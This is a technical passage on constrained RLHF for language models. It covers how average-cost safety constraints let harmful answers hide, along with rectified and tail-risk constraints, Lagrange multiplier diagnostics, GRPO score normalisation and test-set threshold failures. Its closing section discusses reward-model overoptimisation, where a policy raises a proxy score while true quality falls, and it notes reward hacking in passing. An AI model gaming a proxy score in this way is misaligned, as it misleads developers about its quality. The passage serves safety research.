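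Violations during training do no direct harm if the responses go only to scoring models and the developer tests a frozen policy before release. The developer can let the policy oscillate and release an iterate that meets the thresholds. In the Qwen experiment, ZPGPD-HF's apparently feasible iterates averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, compared with 2.74 for ZO-LBPG, so this approach would probably have produced a better model. Some of those iterates may have looked feasible by luck, so the developer would still need to test the chosen one on held-out prompts.

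The oscillations still affect such a developer because whether the final policy complies depends on when training stops. Stopping one of the ZPGPD-HF runs at a random update would have produced a policy with a negative estimated margin 43.5% of the time. Damped or optimistic updates reduce that risk without requiring every earlier iterate to comply.

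## Harmful answers that an average over prompts hides

Costs can cancel within a single policy as well as across training steps. Even if every iterate meets a ceiling on expected cost, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. The table gives invented costs for three policies answering the same six prompts. The ceiling on expected cost is 0, and a positive cost means a harmful answer.

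| Prompt | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | −12 | −3 | −12 |
| Essay feedback | −9 | −3 | −9 |
| Train times | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| Headache tablets | −4 | −2 | −5 |
| Reading a partner's messages | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Making a weapon | +5 | −1 | +12 |
| **Average** | −4 | −2 | −4 |

All three policies meet the ceiling, but a third of policy A's answers are harmful. Policy B gives no harmful answers, yet its margin is half as large as A's.

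Learned costs make this offsetting easy because they are log-odds. Under the cost model of Dai and colleagues, moving an answer from −4 to −12 cuts its chance of an unsafe label only from 1.8% to almost zero. But it lowers the total cost by 8, so another answer can rise from −3 to +5, where an unsafe label is 99% likely, without raising the total.

### Evidence of safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They compared Safe RLHF with their own method, RePO, which penalises harmful answers but does not reward making safe answers safer. In one experiment they trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, chosen so that its average cost started above, near or below the limit. On the set that started below the limit, nearly half of its answers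 were unsafe.

Peng and colleagues ran each method with five seeds and counted the unsafe answers in every batch of 128. In the last steps of training, about a third of the answers in each Safe RLHF batch (roughly 43) were still unsafe, compared with only a few per batch for RePO. The choice of prompts probably makes the problem look larger than it usually is, because Safe RLHF has no violation to correct when the model starts below the limit.

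The gap was smaller on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues released. For this dataset, Peng and colleagues also trained a second model, Llama3.2-3B, and scored the answers with Dai and colleagues' cost model.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
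| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% |

Both Safe RLHF models averaged well below a limit of zero, though nearly a quarter of the Llama model's answers were unsafe. An Alpaca model that Wachi and colleagues trained with their stepwise method averaged −8.32, and 19% of its answers were unsafe. The basic claim that a compliant average can hide many harmful answers is therefore well supported.

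It is less clear how much of RePO's advantage comes from ignoring the credit for safe answers. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that change alone, but other things differed. For Llama, RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF model was the one Dai and colleagues had released, rather than one newly trained under matched settings. The Alpaca result is still suggestive, because the two models' average costs are close and RePO gives less than half as many unsafe answers.

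### The rectified constraint

RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$, so an answer with a cost of −12 counts as 0 and an answer with a cost of +5 still counts as 5. For a general limit $b$, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(y,x) - b,\; 0)\big] = 0.$$

This looks like another constraint on an average, but it requires every answer to comply. None of the terms in the average can be negative, so nothing can offset a positive one. If answers that exceed the limit by at least $\varepsilon$ have a total probability of $p$, the average is at least $p\varepsilon$. It can therefore be zero only if the policy has no chance of producing such an answer, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. (Strictly, answers with a probability of zero don't count.)

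Peng and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty with weight $\lambda$, and after each batch they update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \lambda + \alpha \cdot \text{average of } \max(C, 0)\big).$$

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier falls when the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Here the margin is at best zero, so $\lambda$ can never fall. The usual condition for swapping the max and the min also fails, because it requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and don't call $\lambda$ a Lagrange multiplier.

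### What the stricter constraint costs

Almost no language model can keep every possible answer within a limit, so $\lambda$ would keep growing without a cap. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, training penalizes harm with a fixed weight, much like the fixed-penalty method of Pandit and colleagues, and no longer enforces a limit on every answer.

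The constraint also changes which answers affect the policy update. Safe RLHF gives as much credit for lowering an answer's cost from −9 to −10 as for lowering it from +5 to +4. RePO trains safe answers only for helpfulness and uses only unsafe answers to reduce cost. This is efficient while unsafe answers are common, but if only 1% of answers are unsafe, a batch of 128 contains about one on average, and 28% of batches contain none. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward outputs more often so that training gets more updates from rare failures.

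A limit of exactly zero also leaves no buffer. RePO treats an answer with a cost of −0.1 as safe, although under Dai and colleagues' model a crowdworker would label it unsafe 48% of the time. Training for helpfulness may push answers towards that limit. A limit of −3 would leave a buffer, but it would also penalise more answers that are fine.

Sampling can disprove the rectified constraint but never confirm it. One harmful answer shows a violation, while 128 clean answers to separately drawn prompts show only that fewer than 2.3% of answers are harmful, at 95% confidence. This limits the average excess only if the costs have a known maximum. If the maximum is 20, the average excess is below 0.46. A developer therefore has to allow some small, positive amount of harm and check against that.

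### Violation rate, mean excess and tail average

The amount of harm can be measured in several ways. The violation rate is the share of answers above the limit, and the mean excess is the average of $\max(C - b, 0)$ over all answers, including those that comply. A tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst answers. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines it for the worst share $\varepsilon$ as

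$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1} Q(q)\, dq,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers does not exceed. With six answers and $\varepsilon = 1/3$, it is simply the average of the two highest costs. For policy A, that is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, and the mean excess is (3 + 5)/6 = 1.33.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −4 | −2 | −4 |
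| Violation rate | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Mean excess | 1.33 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Average of the worst third | 4.0 | −1.0 | 4.5 |

All three measures rank B first, but the average cost ranks it last. The three measures differ on the order of A and C. Policy C gives half as many harmful answers as A, but its one harmful answer has a much higher cost. Which of the two is better depends on what the costs mean, and a learned cost of +12 may indicate greater confidence that an answer is harmful rather than greater harm.

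The violation rate is the easiest of the three to check because the exact binomial bound applies to it, but it ignores how severe the violations are. The mean excess accounts for severity, but a policy with a low mean excess can still violate the limit frequently by small amounts.

A ceiling on the tail average also limits the share of answers that are harmful. If the worst 5% of answers have an average cost of at most zero, fewer than 5% of answers can be harmful, since otherwise every answer in that group would have a positive cost. But costs can still offset one another within the tail. If the two worst answers of six have costs of −3 and +2, the worst third averages −0.5 and passes a ceiling of zero, although one answer is harmful. A smaller tail leaves less room for offsetting, but its average is harder to estimate because it contains fewer answers. The worst 5% of a batch of 128 is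 about six answers.

Developers can also target the worst responses directly during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the lowest-reward fraction of responses instead of the average over all responses.

### Rates for each kind of harm

An overall violation rate is itself an average over prompts. If 14 kinds of harm are equally common among the prompts, an overall rate of 2% could mean a rate of 28% for one kind and zero for the rest.

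Peng and colleagues' results vary this much between test sets. They asked GPT-4o to judge the Alpaca models on a sample from PKU-SafeRLHF and on four other sets of prompts:

| Test set | Prompts | Unsafe with Safe RLHF | Unsafe with RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF sample | 100 | 19% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 34% | 15% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 50% | 33% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 57% | 33% |
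| Physical safety | 100 | 78% | 51% |

RePO did better on every set, but about half of its answers on physical safety were unsafe. These prompts ask for bad everyday advice, such as a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to clean your teeth, so they look less dangerous than a request for a weapon. The four other sets also differ from the training data, so the differences in the table reflect both the kind of harm and poor transfer to new prompts. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful outputs from frontier models, likewise found that different models' risks concentrate in different categories, which a single safety score hides.

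Showing that the rate of harmful answers is below 1% in all 14 categories takes at least 299 answers per category, or 4,186 in total, with none of them harmful. A developer who releases the policy only if every category passes doesn't need to split the 5% error rate among the categories, because a policy that breaks the limit in any one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's check. But requiring a policy to pass all 14 checks also makes it more likely that a good policy will be rejected.

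### Constraining the whole cost distribution

A developer can compare the policy's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's instead of choosing one measure. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach and calls it RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance). The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, where at every cost level the trained policy has no more answers above that level than the starting model has. A policy that achieves this is at least as good as the starting model on violation rate, mean excess and every tail average, but it may still be unsafe if the starting model is.

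Strict dominance is hard to train for, so RAD adds up the improvements across the distribution and requires a minimum total $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The formula counts the quantiles where the policy has improved and ignores those where it has got worse. If policy A is the starting model and policy C is the trained one, and each policy's costs are sorted, C is better by 1 in fourth place and by 6 in fifth, so the formula gives 7/6 = 1.17. C therefore passes a requirement of $\kappa = 1$, although the cost of the worst answer has risen from +5 to +12 and the average cost hasn't changed.

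The constraint as trained is therefore weaker than the matching constraint on the mean, which subtracts the losses from the gains. RAD can put more weight on the worst answers, but that doesn't remove the problem. If only the worst third counts, C's improvement is 6/2 = 3, and it passes again even though its tail average has risen from 4.0 to 4.5. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such losses vanish, and report that the losses typically approach zero near the end of training. A developer using RAD should measure them separately.

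Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with $\kappa = 10$ and compared the result with Safe RLHF at a cost limit of −10. The starting model's average cost was about zero, so the target reduction was the same for both methods. They ran three seeds and used the cost model to judge safety.

| Model | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, all quantiles weighted equally | 92% |
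| RAD, weight around one high quantile | 88% |
| RAD, weight on the worst 10% | 97% |

Even with a cost limit as strict as −10, 7% of Safe RLHF's answers were unsafe. RAD did not lower that share when it compared the whole cost distribution with equal weights. Putting the weight on the worst 10% did lower it, but also raised the average cost and made the answers less helpful according to the reward model. On the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged this version of RAD less harmful than Safe RLHF 29% of the time, more harmful 25% of the time, and tied otherwise. RAD and Safe RLHF also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

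### The case for constraining an average

Expected values have advantages for training. Any batch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected cost, and every answer in the batch contributes to it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* explains that the expected cost is also linear in the policy's probabilities. If there is a KL penalty and some policy satisfies the limit with a margin, finding the best policy then reduces to a one-dimensional search for the right multiplier. Tail averages and RAD's constraint lose this structure because they depend on quantiles, which move as the policy changes.

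An average constraint can also work well in practice. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, down from 53.08% for the starting model. The constraint doesn't account for all of that drop, because the later rounds also used a stricter limit and added prompts that earlier versions had failed on.

Most of the offsetting comes from averaging the wrong quantity. A violation rate is the expected value of an indicator cost, so capping it at 1% keeps the linear structure. A very safe answer counts as 0, just like a barely safe one, so it can't offset more harm than the ceiling allows. A small positive ceiling also restores the margin that the rectified constraint lacks, if some policy, perhaps one that refuses often, has a violation rate below that ceiling.

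Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a rate constraint to supervised fine-tuning. For each example in a fixed safety dataset, they measure $\Delta$, how much the log-probability of the safe answer has fallen since the start, and allow at most 5% of examples to have a $\Delta$ above 0.1. Supervised training needs a gradient through $\Delta$, and an indicator has none, so they replace it with a function that is never smaller:

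$$\max\big(1 + 10(\Delta - 0.1),\; 0\big) = \max(10\Delta,\; 0).$$

Requiring this to average at most 0.05 is the same as requiring a mean excess of at most 0.005, so with these settings the rate constraint becomes a rectified constraint with a small allowance. This constraint is conservative, because one example with a large $\Delta$ can use up the allowance for many examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this substitution, since it uses the cost only as a number that scales the update.

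Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on models fine-tuned with data that was half harmful. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to classify sentiment, 34% of answers to harmful prompts were harmful after fine-tuning with the method, compared with 55% after fine-tuning without it and 35% before fine-tuning. The constraint preserved the model's existing level of safety, which was poor. Limiting the share of examples that get worse to 5% does not limit harmful answers to 5%. Limiting harmful answers requires an indicator that scores the policy's own responses.

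The mean excess is also an expected value, so a developer who also wants to limit severity can set separate ceilings on the violation rate and the mean excess, each with its own multiplier. Policy A would exceed a ceiling of 20% on the violation rate, and policy C would exceed a ceiling of 1.5 on the mean excess.

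## What the multipliers reveal, and whether training thresholds hold on test data

A score curve shows whether a policy meets its threshold. The multiplier's curve shows how hard training is pushing to keep it there, which can help to explain a violation. At an exact solution of the constrained problem, every constraint satisfies

$$\lambda_i \, m_i(\pi) = 0,$$

so either the multiplier or the margin is zero. In a run that works, the multiplier usually rises and then falls, as it did for Du and colleagues. Other patterns can point to a problem.

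| Multiplier | Score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Settles at a positive value | On the threshold | The constraint is holding back the objective, as intended |
| Keeps rising, or nears its maximum | Stuck in violation | The threshold is unreachable, or the weight isn't reaching the policy |
| Near zero | Far inside the limit | The policy would comply anyway, or it is needlessly cautious |

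Training a policy without the constraint distinguishes between the two explanations in the last row. If that policy also stays within the limit, the constraint does not reduce the reward. If it exceeds the limit, something other than a near-zero multiplier must be keeping the constrained policy within it.

### How expected cost responds to the multiplier

The link between multiplier and cost is easiest to see without any training. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, doesn't change the model's weights. It samples 20 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. It fixes the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance by calibrating on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

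The experiments swept $\lambda$ for two models with about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. In both cases, the expected cost crossed its limit near the calibrated value. Smaller multipliers violated the limit, and larger ones gave up helpfulness for safety that the limit didn't require. A second experiment recalibrated the Llama multiplier for a series of limits:

| Limit on expected cost | Calibrated multiplier | Expected cost |
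|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None (infeasible) | – |

The limit of −2 is an example of a harmless zero multiplier, because the most helpful responses already have an average cost of −3.50. At the other end, raising the multiplier tenfold, from 1.66 to 17.37, lowers the cost by only 0.14. The theory behind LARA explains why. For the best policy at each $\lambda$ under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$,

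$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid x)\big].$$

A higher multiplier lowers the cost by favouring the safer responses among those the model already gives to a prompt. Once those responses all have nearly the same cost, raising the multiplier further has little effect. A steep rise in the multiplier with only a small drop in cost therefore suggests that the threshold is close to the lowest cost the model can reach.

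The calibrated multipliers are slightly cautious. LARA resamples its calibration data 10,000 times and uses the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers to allow for differences between the calibration prompts and later ones. Interpolating between the rows for −3.75 and −4.00 suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42 would have met the limit of −4, whereas LARA used 0.61.

The sweep's results also depend on which judge scores the responses. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed with the multiplier. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation, so GPT-4o-mini may have been rating overall quality. Its ratings therefore provide little independent evidence that a higher multiplier made the responses safer.

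### Unreachable thresholds

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tested how an impossible constraint affects training by requiring a simulated game character never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, this was replaced with a constraint the character could meet, and training continued for another 2.5 million. The multiplier on the impossible constraint kept growing, and the policy updates became so large that performance collapsed.

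Their remedy is to train an unrestricted number $z_k$ for each constraint and convert these numbers, called logits, into multipliers that sum to one with the objective's weight $\lambda_R$:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This kept training stable, but it makes the multiplier curves harder to read. A multiplier of 0.99 gives a single constraint 99 times the objective's weight, and a multiplier of 0.999 gives it 999 times, yet the two look almost the same on a plot. One multiplier can also fall just because another has risen. Plotting the logits as well avoids both problems.

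An agent may also be able to do its main task while meeting any one threshold, yet struggle to do it while meeting all of them. Roy and colleagues' agent could complete its navigation task under any one of five constraints. With all five, it learned to satisfy them but never completed the task, because the constraints left very little weight on the objective. Adding another constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, solved this. A developer who sees every constraint met but no improvement in the objective should therefore check $\lambda_R$.

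*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a separate multiplier for each state of a simulated robot. It classifies a state as infeasible if the multiplier is above 2, a rule-of-thumb cut-off. The predicted cost alone couldn't distinguish these states from ones where the current policy violates the constraint but a better policy would satisfy it. A language model would need a multiplier for each type of prompt to do the same, which could show that a threshold can't be met for some requests only.

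### Weights that don't reach the policy

A threshold can also look unreachable because of how the training algorithm combines the scores. Girgis and colleagues found such a fault in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score $s_i$ with the group's average $\bar s$:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

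where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

With a reward $R$ and costs $C_k$, the obvious approach is to mix them into a single score, $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, and then normalise $S$. To see what this does to the weights, write $Z_R = (R - \bar R)/\sigma_R$ for the normalised reward and $Z_k$ for each normalised cost. Since $R - \bar R = \sigma_R Z_R$, and likewise for the costs,

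$$A^{\text{mixed first}} = \frac{S - \bar S}{\sigma_S} = \frac{\lambda_R \sigma_R}{\sigma_S} Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k \sigma_k}{\sigma_S} Z_k.$$

The effective weight on a normalised cost is therefore $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$ instead of $\lambda_k$. It depends on how much that cost happens to vary within the group. It also depends on every other multiplier, because they all affect $\sigma_S$. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each score first and then mix:

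$$A^{\text{normalised first}} = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k.$$

Here the effective weights are the multipliers themselves.

In an invented example of four drives through the same scene, progress has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Leaving the road, scored 0 or 1, has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Drive | Progress | Left the road | Advantage, mixed first | Advantage, normalised first |
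|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | −0.56 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | −1.30 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | No | +1.30 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | No | +0.56 | −0.60 |

When the scores are mixed first, $\sigma_S$ is 0.108, so progress has an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.05/0.108 = 0.37 and leaving the road has 0.2 × 0.5/0.108 = 0.93. Leaving the road counts for more, although its multiplier is only a quarter as large. The values for drives 1 and 4 have opposite signs under the two methods.

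If the multiplier rises and changes the weights to 0.67 on cost and 0.33 on progress, normalising first gives exactly those effective weights. Mixing first raises the effective weight on cost only from 0.93 to 0.98, but nearly halves the effective weight on progress, from 0.37 to 0.20.

The distortion is greatest when only one score varies. If no drive leaves the road, $\sigma_S = \lambda_R\sigma_R$, so the effective weight on progress is 1 whether $\lambda_R$ is 0.8 or 0.001. Normalising each score before combining them keeps that weight at $\lambda_R$.

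Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this cancellation in agents trained on text-based household tasks. The agents received a small bonus for correctly predicting their next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation, so normalising amplified it. Wang set the bonus's coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, with no trend. In all three runs, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

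### Needless caution in the gridworld

Girgis and colleagues compared the two approaches in their gridworld, where the agent must reach a goal while staying within the 1% limits on lava and low battery. With normalised scores, both violation rates rose towards their limits, whereas with mixed scores they dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there.

The multipliers were small throughout the mixed run because the policy already complied, as in the last row of the first table. The effective weights were larger and much noisier, and at one point the goal and lava weights swapped order. Loosening the battery limit to 10% didn't help, as the agent still kept both rates near zero. When a rate started to rise, the effective weights changed too sharply and the agent often failed to reach its goal.

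Runs with fixed weights confirm that the multiplier updates were not the cause. With mixed scores, a lava weight of 0.01 brought the lava rate close to its minimum and larger weights made little difference, whereas with normalised scores the rate fell gradually as the weight increased. Groups in which every episode reaches the goal, or none does, would produce the result for mixed scores, because the reward doesn't vary within such a group and even a tiny lava weight takes full effect.

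A policy that never touches lava complies with the constraint, and a developer might prefer it if lava stood for something dangerous. But here the extra caution came with worse and less reliable performance in reaching the goal.

### A stuck score in the driving task

The same fault had the opposite effect in the driving simulation. Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and outputs a planned path. As in the gridworld, each kind of violation was limited to 1% of drives, so at least 99% had to stay within the drivable area. The objective combined progress along the route with comfort and other measures.

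With mixed scores, compliance with the drivable area stayed below 99% throughout training, although its multiplier came close to the maximum of 1. The weight on the objective approached zero, but progress kept improving until late in the run, when it declined only slowly.

The drivable-area threshold was reachable, although the multiplier and compliance curves alone could suggest otherwise. With normalised scores, the same model satisfied the constraint in training. Without normalisation, the policy kept improving on an objective that was supposed to have almost no weight, so the weights weren't having their intended effect. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the scores vary. Groups in which all 16 drives stayed on the road probably contributed too, because progress would get its full effective weight in those groups.

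With normalised scores, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more common. The collision multiplier then rose sharply and pushed the drivable-area multiplier down. The multipliers alone do not show how much of the drop in the drivable-area multiplier came from better compliance and how much from the requirement that the weights sum to one.

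The normalised version's advantage on test scenes was smaller than one might expect from the curves. On 450 difficult real scenes, it stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the mixed version. If the scenes are independent, that difference is about two standard errors.

### Is normalising first always better?

Other researchers had already proposed normalising each score separately. *MO-GRPO* (2025) argues that GRPO otherwise favours the rewards with the highest variance, which makes it vulnerable to reward hacking. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward before adding them. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared the two approaches directly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It found that accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and gradually declined when the rewards were combined before normalisation.

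But normalising first changes the problem that training solves. In the original Lagrangian, a multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that mixing first preserves the multipliers' relative weights within a group and changes only the overall scale. In the example with four drives, drive 1 has a Lagrangian score of 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52, below the group's average of 0.58, so mixing first is right to discourage it. Normalising first also makes the penalty for a violation depend on how rare violations are in the group. A lone violation in a group of 16 gets a normalised cost of 3.9, while each violation gets 1.0 if half the group violates.

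Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. For constrained training this is usually a good trade, because the multiplier update responds to the measured violation rate and can correct a wrong multiplier over time. This works only if raising the multiplier reliably changes the policy.

The case for *GDPO* is weaker when the weights are fixed. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. Average accuracy with *GDPO* was within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. Their own method, which had the best average at every size, keeps the mixed score but divides it by a number based only on the correlations between rewards. Since that number doesn't depend on how much each score varies, a reward with a tiny weight would still have a tiny effect even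 when it is the only one that varies. This method might also suit constrained training, but the coding experiments used fixed weights.

Whichever method a developer uses, plotting $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$ next to $\lambda_k$ shows whether mixing has distorted the weights.

### From training problems to test problems

Girgis and colleagues ran their school maths experiment on the GSM8K problem set, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The objective was brevity, subject to thresholds for correctness, format and valid integers. The correctness threshold depended on the model's size, and the other two were both 99%.

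Mixing before normalising weakened a constraint here too. The 7-billion-parameter model got 73.1% of test problems right with answers averaging 120 tokens, compared with 88.7% and 257 tokens when normalising came first. A strong model often gets every answer in a group right, so the differences in reward within that group come from brevity rather than correctness.

The experiment provides less evidence about adaptive multipliers, which may hardly have changed during training. Girgis and colleagues updated the logits with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0001, and Adam typically changes a parameter by no more than its learning rate per update. They trained for four passes through roughly 7,500 problems. If each update used 32 problems, there were about 930 updates, which could change the ratio between two multipliers by at most about 20%.

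They report that the models respected all the thresholds on the training set. On the test set, even the models trained with normalised scores fell short on correctness:

| Model size | Correctness threshold | Test correctness | Shortfall | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.712 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 3.0 |
| 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.802 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 8.9 |
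| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 7.2 |

The standard errors assume one answer to each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. Sampling error can't plausibly explain any of the three shortfalls. About 390 problems would have been enough to show a violation at 95% confidence for the smallest model, and fewer than 70 for each of the others.

Girgis and colleagues call the shift small, but it looks larger when measured by error rate. The 7-billion-parameter model was allowed to get at most 5% of problems wrong, but it got 11.3% wrong on the test set. The 3-billion-parameter model was allowed to get 10% wrong and got 19.8% wrong.

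The other two constraints held up better. The smallest model clearly missed both, with 95.3% of answers in the right format and 96.6% valid integers. The two larger models scored between 98.7% and 99.6%, so close to the 99% threshold that the test set can confirm only one of the four results as a pass, the largest model's 99.6% for valid integers. The better results on these constraints make sense because a model can use the same format on every problem but has to work out each answer separately.

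The driving policy also missed thresholds on its test scenes. With normalised scores, its 92.8% for the drivable area was about five standard errors below the 99% threshold, and its 95.7% for avoiding collisions was more than three standard errors below. Only its 98.9% for driving direction was close enough to the threshold that chance could explain the gap. But the test scenes were deliberately harder than the training data, so the shortfall reflects both overfitting and the harder scenes. On GSM8K, overfitting is the more likely cause because the training and test problems are of the same kind.

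### Setting multipliers on validation data

Ordinary classifiers are known to overfit constraints. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) warn in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* that we should expect a model that meets a constraint on its training data to violate it slightly on new data. The multiplier can't correct this if it is updated using the same training data, because it stops rising once the training margin reaches zero.

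Cotter and colleagues therefore train the model on one part of the data and update the multipliers using the margin on a separate validation set. In their theory, how much the margin differs between validation and new data then depends on the number of constraints and the size of the validation set, not of the model. They report that splitting the data improved compliance on new data even in experiments where the theory's assumptions didn't hold.

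For GSM8K, this would mean setting aside some training problems, sampling answers to them at each update, and using those answers only to adjust the multipliers. The correctness multiplier would then keep rising until the model met its threshold on problems it hadn't trained on. If the 3-billion-parameter model can't solve 90% of new problems, its validation score would level off below the threshold while the multiplier kept rising, showing that the threshold is unreachable on new problems even if training scores are good.

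Raising the training threshold wouldn't work as well. Adding the observed shortfall to the 7-billion-parameter model's threshold gives 0.95 + 0.063 = 1.013, which would require more than 100% of training answers to be correct. But using validation data means the model must generate extra answers that don't train it. And because every multiplier update reuses the validation problems, the finished policy still needs to be tested on held-out problems.

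## Thresholds met on a score that has stopped tracking quality

The failure of Girgis and colleagues' maths models was visible because their test scores were below the thresholds. But a policy can also meet its threshold on a score that no longer measures what the developer wanted. For instance, a cost model might give low costs to some harmful answers, or a reward model might score long answers higher than good ones.

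More samples show more clearly whether a policy meets its threshold, but not whether the score is still a good measure. Suppose a developer wants at most 6% of answers to be harmful and uses a cost model to flag the harmful ones. If $F$ is the share of answers the model flags and $H$ is the share that people would judge harmful, then

$$H = F + (H - F).$$

Scoring more answers gives a better estimate of $F$ but no information about the gap $H - F$. To measure the gap, people have to judge some of the same answers.

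In an invented example, the cost model flags 5% of 20,000 answers. The 95% upper bound on $F$ is 5.3%, so the policy seems to comply. People then judge a random 400 of these answers and find 20 harmful ones that the model passed and 4 harmless ones that it flagged. The gap between $H$ and $F$ is therefore about 16/400, or 4 percentage points, so the estimate of $H$ is 9%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The lower bound on $H$ is about 7%, so the policy violates the limit. Having people judge 1,600 answers would halve the standard error, but scoring 200,000 answers with the cost model would leave it at 1.2 points.

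### Gold models

Human judgements are expensive, and it takes many of them to detect a small change in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth, used it to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

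Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed with an average of zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat x.$$

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to 0.75 extra points of gold score on average. A floor on the proxy would still be useful in this case, and the developer could raise the floor to allow for the noise. But past the peak that Gao and colleagues observed, quality falls as the proxy score rises, so raising the floor makes the policy worse.

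### Retraining the reward model

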